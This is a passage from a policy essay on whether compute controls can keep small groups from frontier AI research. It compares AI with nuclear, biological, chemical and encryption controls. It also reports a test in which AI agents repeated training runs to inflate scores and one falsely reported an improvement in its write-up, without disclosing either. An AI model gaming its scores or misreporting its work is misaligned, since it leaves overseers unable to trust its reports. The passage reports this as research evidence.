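A thousandth is a high estimate for a small group. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, a thousandth of a year's spending is about $40 million, the budget of a well-funded start-up. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year. If a third of Anthropic's spending goes on research, a group with eight chips has about a hundred-thousandth as much research compute.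 The formula then gives the group 0.6 percent of the company's rate of progress, and it would need 12,000 times the labour to catch up.

Even this assumes the group starts with as many researchers as the company. If it had ten researchers to the company's thousand, and a thousandth of the compute, it would progress at about 0.35 percent of the company's rate.

The exponents are very uncertain, and small changes in them matter a great deal:

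| Exponent on compute | Exponent on labour | Progress with a thousandth of the compute | Labour needed to offset the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 13% | 19× |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.5% | 285× |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1,000× |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.6% | 32,000× |

Experts "disagree wildly" about how far a shortage of compute would hold back software progress, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Scher notes that it is not publicly known how far compute limits frontier research.

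The form of the equation could also be wrong. It implies that enough labour can always replace missing compute, but without experiments, more researchers may only produce more untested ideas. A thousandfold cut in compute is also far outside anything a leading company has experienced, so even an equation that describes Anthropic well might fail for a group with one server.

The formula could be too pessimistic because it describes steady progress with current methods, and somebody might discover a different approach to AI that needs little compute. Scher thinks that if poorly resourced researchers made any progress, it would be either slow or through a new paradigm of this kind. Nobody can rule out such a discovery, but saying that it is possible is a much weaker claim than saying that small groups can do what frontier companies now do.

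### Could AI agents supply the labour?

A small group that can't hire thousands of researchers might use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best evidence on what agents add to AI research comes from inside a large company, Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

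METR estimated from an index of benchmarks that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The increase surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

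Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than double the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the increase in labour from METR's result. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If training runs are growing no faster than before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute matter equally in finding those methods, labour must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because the easiest ideas are found first. A tenfold increase means that AI helps as much as if every researcher could do ten days' work in a day, including the thinking and the meetings. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

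Suppose the group with a thousandth of the compute got the same tenfold boost. Its pace of progress would rise 3.5-fold, from 4.5 percent to about 16 percent of the company's pace without AI. That would help the group reach a fixed level of capability sooner, but it would not help the group catch up with the company, which has the agents too.

Tadepalli argues that METR's estimate gives AI too much credit. When researchers become more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it didn't rule out growth in the compute used for experiments. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew in proportion to its researchers' productivity, the credit is split 55 to 45 under the formula. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from 80 percent to 44 percent,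 and experiment compute accounts for 36 percent.

Outsiders don't know how much Anthropic's research compute grew, so this is inferred from what Anthropic had reason to do. It also assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added fewer chips and AI contributed more. Still, one employee told METR that researchers were now short of ideas and compute, and no longer of code, as one would expect if agents had made programming easy and experiments had become the constraint.

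Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the finding that extra labour roughly doubled the speed of progress as evidence that compute doesn't tightly limit research. That evidence is weaker if much of the doubling came from extra chips. Davidson also thinks that compute could become a tighter limit later, and a small group with eight chips would reach such a limit long before Anthropic did.

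### How well do agents do research alone?

A group that lacks expert researchers needs agents that can do more than assist. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI on a budget that a small group could afford. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 chip-hours, or about 16 days on an eight-chip server. They had to invent a method for improving a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method, developed by human researchers and unseen by either model, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

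GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement, although it reported one in its write-up. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. An inexperienced group might have believed the write-ups. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the models' research, which uses up some of the labour the agents were meant to save.

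Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method. Fable 5.1 also tried to reconstruct it but gave up after several bad results. This suggests that agents can struggle to carry out an idea even when they already have it. However, the test covers only one discovery, and agents might do better on another.

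Agents do much better when a task has a clear score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation tasks. A small group can therefore already hand much of its programming to agents, but it still needs someone who can choose a promising question and recognise a false result. Anthropic needs such people too, since people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer*. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this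 might change soon.

If it does change, the group will still need compute to run its agents. It can rent agents from a company, but the company may notice what they are doing and cut them off. It can also run an open-weight model, but the strongest one is too large for eight H100s, and a smaller one would take up chips that the group needs for experiments. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much compute to running their own models as outsiders use. Better agents will make each member of a small group more productive, but whoever owns the most chips will get the largest share of the new labour.

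## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

Frontier AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips, much as a nuclear weapon depends on a few kilograms of scarce metal. Supporters of AI controls find this encouraging, because governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling that metal. Sceptics such as McGinnis argue that AI research, unlike building a bomb, does not need an industry. To judge between them, it helps to know what kept nuclear weapons from spreading.

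Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual survey.

Officials once expected many more nuclear states. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grant-making programme on nuclear weapons, recounts their forecasts in Asterisk magazine. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might be able to build the bomb by the 1970s. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA thought ten more countries had the means and the motive. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

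### Why secrecy was not enough

Secrecy about how to design a bomb does not explain this. The best evidence is the Nth Country Experiment, a classified American project that ran from 1964 to 1967. The Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from public sources. Neither had worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

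The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published records of the project. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but not its secret information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, in case the committee's reactions gave something away. After about three person-years of work, they had a design for a plutonium bomb detailed enough for a machine shop to make. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

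Nobody built the device, so the conclusion that it would have worked rests on expert judgement. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have managed it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers at Los Alamos did not. Still, a government that wanted a bomb could probably find three physicists that good.

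The plutonium would have been much harder to get. The project's report estimated that producing 50 kilograms would take a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process the uranium and plutonium. Building these facilities would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, and running them would cost about $10 million a year and require several hundred staff.

### From uranium to a weapon

There are two routes to the material for a bomb. The first starts with uranium ore, which mills turn into a concentrated powder called yellowcake. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Centrifuges, fast-spinning machines, enrich the uranium, which means they raise that share, to a few percent for power-station fuel. The same machines, rearranged, can raise it to around 90 percent for a bomb. The second route starts in a reactor, which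 turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the spent fuel.

Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the hardest step in making a nuclear bomb is obtaining the *fissile material*, uranium or plutonium. Design and assembly are simple by comparison. Enrichment and reprocessing need specialised plants, and intelligence agencies may notice if a state buys parts for them abroad. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, so inspectors can measure them with detectors and find stray particles by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

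The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, works from an estimate that a first bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics think the true amounts could be between an eighth and a half as large. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the material it holds.

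An enrichment plant's purpose can be unclear even when the plant is visible. The rules allow states to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a government can obey them and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon, as Robichaud puts it in Asterisk.

### How the controls grew

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, was the first and most ambitious plan for nuclear control. States would have surrendered the technology to an international body, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. One argues that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make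 American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely.

Today's system of nuclear controls grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers promised not to share weapons technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

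The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The United States had also been spreading civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s through its Atoms for Peace programme, which brought more countries closer to a bomb.

India's nuclear test in 1974 prompted a stronger response. Exporting countries listed equipment they would sell only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. The United States promised to protect allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union kept its own allies from pursuing them. States that broke the rules risked sanctions or attack.

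Robichaud argues that most states could have built a bomb with enough effort but decided it was not worth it. About two dozen countries still keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge. On this account, scarce material gave governments time and made cheating expensive, but most chose not to try because of alliances and a growing norm against the bomb. Governments may find it harder to refuse advanced AI, because it promises economic growth as well as military power.

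### What happened to the secret programmes

Several states joined the treaty and pursued a bomb anyway. The start dates below are approximate because governments hid these decisions and often made them in stages.

| State | Secret work began | Exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Early 1980s | 1991 | UN inspectors destroyed the programme after the Gulf War |
| Libya | 1970s | 2003 | Libya gave up the programme without having built a weapon |
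| North Korea | About 1980 | 1992 | North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Israel bombed the reactor |

This is a poor record of detection. Iraq came close to a weapon while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Safeguards at the time were meant to stop states from diverting material out of known plants, and Baker finds no case of a state even attempting such diversion on a significant scale. The safeguards were not designed to find secret plants. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would do that.

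After Iraq, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country. The inspectors still depend heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. Nobody has publicly identified a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant that a state built or ran while under the Protocol, but few states have tested it. Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons while following the Protocol, and inspectors there found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites.

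The record of preventing weapons is much better. No state is publicly known to have acquired a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the treaty, although Baker cites a count of seven that tried. A perfectly hidden arsenal would not appear in this record, but a government that wants to deter its enemies has good reason to reveal its weapons.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been much better at prevention than at detection, partly because making fissile material is slow. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret work for about a decade, and Iraq still had no bomb. Monitors of AI would have far less time, because a frontier training run can finish within months. If they took a decade to notice one, the model would already have been in use for years. They would need to find the data centre while its owner was still building it, or soon afterwards.

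Detection also does not guarantee enforcement. Inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but years of diplomacy failed to stop the programme. SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. The wider system of nuclear treaties is weakening too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and in May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

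### Comparing the two technologies

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, in large numbers for frontier training |
| Physical footprint | Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, with radioactive traces | Large data centres for frontier training, but much less equipment to run or adapt a finished model |
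| Copyability | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who holds a model's parameters can copy them almost for free |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Uses in nearly every industry |
| Capable actors | Nine states, and about two dozen more with some of the capability | A few companies at the frontier, and many more close behind |
| Visibility of a test | Sensors can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away | A developer can test a model indoors with no outside sign |
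| Whether possession deters | Yes, if rivals know about the weapon | Uncertain, and an owner can benefit from a model without revealing it |

The features near the top of the table are the most encouraging for AI governance, at least for frontier training. Copyability weakens the comparison most. The Nth Country physicists produced a bomb design, but anyone who stole it would still have needed a reactor. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also gets the result of the expensive step, which is training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) finds no obvious nuclear parallel to this.

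A nuclear test is also a public event. An international network of about 300 sensor stations picks up the sound waves and airborne particles that explosions produce, and according to Baker it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Even if every other safeguard fails, the world usually learns that a new state has the bomb. A company or government that trained a dangerous model in secret could test it and use it for months without any comparable signal. (Nuclear deterrence has its own advocates as a model for AI rivalry, which the later discussion of national races covers.)

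### Are chips like uranium?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the strongest version of the comparison. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, licensing sales and tracking each chip to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from amassing them. They argue that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the quantity of fissile material affects the force of a bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise compares training a model to enriching uranium, and proposes an international agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. It does not ask governments to commit to either soon, because stricter export controls would keep the option open.

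In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. The items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, according to Sastry and colleagues, while a single company performs some steps in making advanced chips. Chipmakers could also build in features that report a chip's location or disable it, which is impossible with uranium.

In other ways, chips are harder to control than nuclear material. They emit no radiation, so a customs officer cannot find them with a radiation detector. They are also far more numerous. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of them, and their owners can use the same chips for drug research or online shopping. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips in 2022. Regulators can therefore more easily leave phones and laptops alone, but consumer chips may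 one day be good enough to train dangerous models.

A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, as Sastry and colleagues note, because it does the processing. It processes data, and the product is a trained model. Nuclear inspectors can check the centrifuges, weigh the uranium that goes in and measure the enriched uranium that comes out. AI inspectors could count the chips, but they could not weigh a model or tell from one copy how many others existed.

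A bomb also requires a minimum amount of plutonium, which is set by physics even if the IAEA's estimates are several times too high. The compute needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, has no known minimum and keeps falling. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and benchmark performance, but according to Kaplan's more recent account, better methods have lately mattered more.

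### The case against the comparison

Some critics say the comparison makes AI look more controllable than it is. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that companies built 51 of the notable machine-learning models of 2023 and governments built only two. They also argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium, but an AI system that helps chemists find medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They would prefer governments to agree on how to behave, such as by not using AI in influence operations, rather than try to stop the technology from spreading. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that AI may spread too fast for traditional treaties.

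The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurrier than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. AI has no equivalent scale, and experts do not agree on which AI activities are unsafe. Klyman and Piliero's argument is strongest for finished models, which are hard to contain once they spread. It is weaker for training frontier models, and they accept that governments can restrict who has the chips for it.

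A different criticism comes from opponents of AI treaties. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability, for which countries compete by building up chip factories, computing power, skilled workers and electricity. The same model can help with legal work and then with online fraud, and an inspector who counted models would see no difference. (By the article's own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument, and the two authors edited it.)

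This is a good objection to copying the American and Soviet missile treaties, because no particular number of AI models is safe. It is a weaker objection to copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because nuclear technology is dual-use, IAEA inspectors in countries without nuclear weapons keep accounts of nuclear material, mostly in civilian plants, rather than counting weapons.

Dodge and Hochberg also want to use the chip bottleneck, through strict American and allied controls that keep chips, cloud computing and chip-making tools from China and other rivals. They reject a treaty because they expect China to cheat and think nobody could verify its compliance. Those would be reasons to distrust a treaty on any technology, including one that was purely a weapon.

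### What has to carry over

Supporters of chip controls can answer both criticisms by making a narrower claim. Hatz observes that Sastry and colleagues borrow only the logic of controlling an input and do not propose copying nuclear institutions. That logic works only if AI depends on an input that outsiders can detect and count, that only a few suppliers make, and that governments can keep from particular buyers. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute meets these conditions better than data, algorithms or skilled people do.

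On this version, nuclear history shows that controlling an input has worked once, for a technology that many governments wanted. It is not evidence that AI can be controlled, because whether the approach can work again depends on facts about chips. The history is still useful for its warnings. Hatz argues that differences between the two technologies can be instructive, since we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The Baruch Plan suggests that rivals will reject rules that preserve the leader's advantage, and Iraq shows the danger of inspecting only the sites that a government declares.

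The narrower claim applies only to people who need to train a new frontier model, not to those who can download one or wait for training to get cheaper. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may therefore delay the spread of a capability more than prevent it, and that governments would need to use the delay to prepare defences.

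## What do biology, chemistry and cryptography show?

Nuclear controls depend on a scarce metal and the large plants that produce it. Biologists, chemists and programmers can do dangerous work in ordinary buildings, with equipment that thousands of people own, so their fields are more like AI research as McGinnis imagined it.

A control that does not stop all the forbidden work may still slow it or keep it small, because people in hiding can't hire openly, buy in bulk or ask outsiders for help. When people say that a control failed, they often mean only that some of the work continued.

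### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species, producing recombinant DNA. One of them, Paul Berg, was working with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague warned that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he postponed the work. In July 1974 he and other leading scientists published a letter in *Science* asking everyone to stop recombinant DNA research until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

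The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause in recombinant DNA research the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and reports that everybody observed it, though many scientists protested. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict rules.

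The National Institutes of Health (NIH), an American government agency that funds medical research, issued those rules in 1976. They required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside the lab. Legislators also proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH still had power over scientists because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

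This pause was unusually easy to keep. The conference was only seven months away, the scientists who asked for the pause were giving up their own experiments, and anyone who broke it would probably have had trouble publishing the results. AI companies have much more money at stake and no single public funder. The nearest equivalent to the NIH may be the few companies that make advanced chips or rent them out, but they profit when AI research speeds up.

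Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, so the claim that everyone complied can only apply to scientists who worked openly. In 1971 the Soviet leadership had secretly ordered its biologists to develop modern biotechnology for the military.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft included a way to verify compliance, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty while starting a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

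Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives several reasons why the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and ambitious scientists saw military funding as a way to bring in genetic engineering. Military planners also distrusted President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American programme. The United States destroyed its weapons in front of journalists and let Soviet officials visit a former weapons site, but the visitors complained that the tour was superficial.

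American intelligence may have deepened this distrust. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the United States ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Its effect is uncertain because no available Politburo document mentions the campaign. If real, public disarmament did not convince a rival, an AI company's promise to slow down is unlikely to do so.

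Much of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with dozens of facilities. Its institutes did some ordinary research as cover. Officials told some of the staff that the secret work was defensive, and very few people had clearance to know its real purpose. At one virus institute, about 30 of the 4,200 staff did. Others may have guessed it, and one senior scientist later said only the very naive could have failed to guess.

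Western governments had clues, including an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials denied any violation. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to the West in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times as large as American and British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, another senior official, defected in 1992, and President Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation that year. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed in disputes over access. Russia now denies that the programme was offensive.

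The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported in September that negotiators had five days of talks left to finish proposals, including some on verification, for a 2027 conference. In December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told members that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

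Biopreparat is the strongest historical evidence that a state can hide a large research programme. It stayed hidden despite its size because a laboratory that develops weapons can look like one that develops vaccines. Similarly, a satellite can show a data centre but not what its owner is training there. Secret work was slow, however. By about 1990, the Soviet Union had tested its genetically engineered weapons and had them ready, but its stockpiles contained only older, unmodified microbes. AI monitors could not count on having as much time as the Soviet programme or Iraq's secret nuclear work allowed.

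### What inspections added for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare their weapons, their weapons plants and many civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

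The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new poison. A similar rule for AI would cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. But an inspector can identify a chemical in a sample, and AI has no equivalent test.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. The next year, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, which Russia denied. In both cases the main evidence came from the attacks, not from routine inspections.

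A member that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council can vote to block the inspection. No member has ever requested one. A government might have to reveal its intelligence sources to justify the request, and if inspectors found nothing, a guilty state would look innocent. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but an AI treaty should not depend on governments being willing to accuse each other.

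### What a rich cult could not do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, is the best test of what a private group can do with money and secrecy. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's weapons programmes, drawing on interviews that Danzig, Sageman and Leighton used to reconstruct them in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and two dozen properties, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons.

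The cult's biological attacks apparently hurt nobody. Some members accidentally exposed themselves and did not fall ill. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. It fell far short of the apocalypse the cult wanted to bring about.

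Part of the difference was *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Richard Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a trained chemist could do more by following a recipe. The head of the cult's biological programme had done doctoral work on viruses but lacked this feel for bacteria.

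Fear of the police also held the cult back. It avoided suppliers who might have kept records, and it probably never obtained a dangerous strain. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons programme, but the cult thought a raid was coming, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. The police also missed a good chance to discover the programme in 1993, when neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack.

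Bleek warns against drawing firm conclusions from one strange and often incompetent group. Still, the case gives some reason to doubt that a secretive group could train a frontier model, which also takes practical skill. But someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need that skill, because its makers have already done the training. Mistakes are also less dangerous in AI, since a failed training run wastes money, while a mistake in making a nerve agent can kill the person making it.

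### Software that nobody could recall

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had a near-monopoly on strong encryption until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers communicate secretly. The United States left domestic use of encryption unrestricted, but it classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it.

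According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, officials generally allowed commercial exports with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

Companies mostly complied. Many sold weaker versions abroad or stayed out of foreign markets (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which offered strong encryption to anyone with a computer. Hidden Heroes' *The Crypto Wars* describes its public announcement on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Copies soon spread abroad, and the government could not get them back even though it knew who had written the program. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann but dropped the case in January 1996,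 according to BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy*.

The rules also restricted code in electronic form more tightly than the same code in print. Officials let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Peter Junger, a law professor, could export a printed chapter containing code but needed a licence to put encryption programs on a website. Both sued, as did Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, and all three argued that source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, was speech under the First Amendment.

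These cases had mixed results, although people often say they established a right to publish code. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, then withdrew its opinion that September to rehear the case. The suit ended in 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Another appeals court held in Junger's case that source code was protected speech, but added that national security might still justify controlling it. A trial court dismissed Karn's constitutional claims.

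Commercial pressure probably mattered more. Foreign companies already offered strong encryption, and experts expected the controls to cost American firms billions of dollars. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the controls as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s. The government relaxed them in stages from 1996. By January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

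PGP is the clearest example of a failure to contain software, but it is a better comparison for open-weight models than for frontier training. One person could write it, an ordinary computer could run it, and the key mathematics had already been public for 15 years.

### The same question about AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The government lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

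Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such controls cannot work because customers will go elsewhere. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could download it. The timing is weak evidence for their argument, because Z.ai must have trained the model before the order. But a customer who has lost access once has good reason to keep an alternative, as foreign buyers of encryption did.

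It is also unclear whether the order was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends a question to a model never receives its code or parameters, so the company may not have exported anything. Export rules also exempt widely available software, which might protect open-weight models. If so, export law most clearly covers a company that privately gives a model's parameters to a foreigner.

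Still, Anthropic was able to switch off two models for the whole world, which nobody could have done with PGP. Controls on a model should therefore come before its developer publishes the parameters. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to choose which models to control. A government can restrict only models that give adversaries something they can't get elsewhere, or every model with a dangerous capability. The narrower rule costs companies less, but by the time officials prove that a capability is new, it may already have spread.

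### When restraint has lasted

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, looked at more than a century of arms control to see why some agreements lasted. States must first want restraint, which depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have kept them because they are so useful. Restraint must also be feasible: the rule must be clear, states must be able to obey it and check that others do, and the agreement should not need too many countries.

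By these standards, AI is a difficult case. Armed forces expect it to be very valuable, and many countries can develop some form of it. Lamberth and Scharre think that a ban on all military AI would fail but that states might agree to ban particular uses. They also think that controls on the specialised chips behind the most capable models might work even if some chips evaded them, since a violator would need a large number.

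The history of chemical weapons also shows how a narrow rule can fail. Before the First World War, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany released the gas from canisters in its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, so it did not technically break the ban. Limits on training compute leave a similar gap, because a model distilled from a larger one can be highly capable and still fall under the limit.

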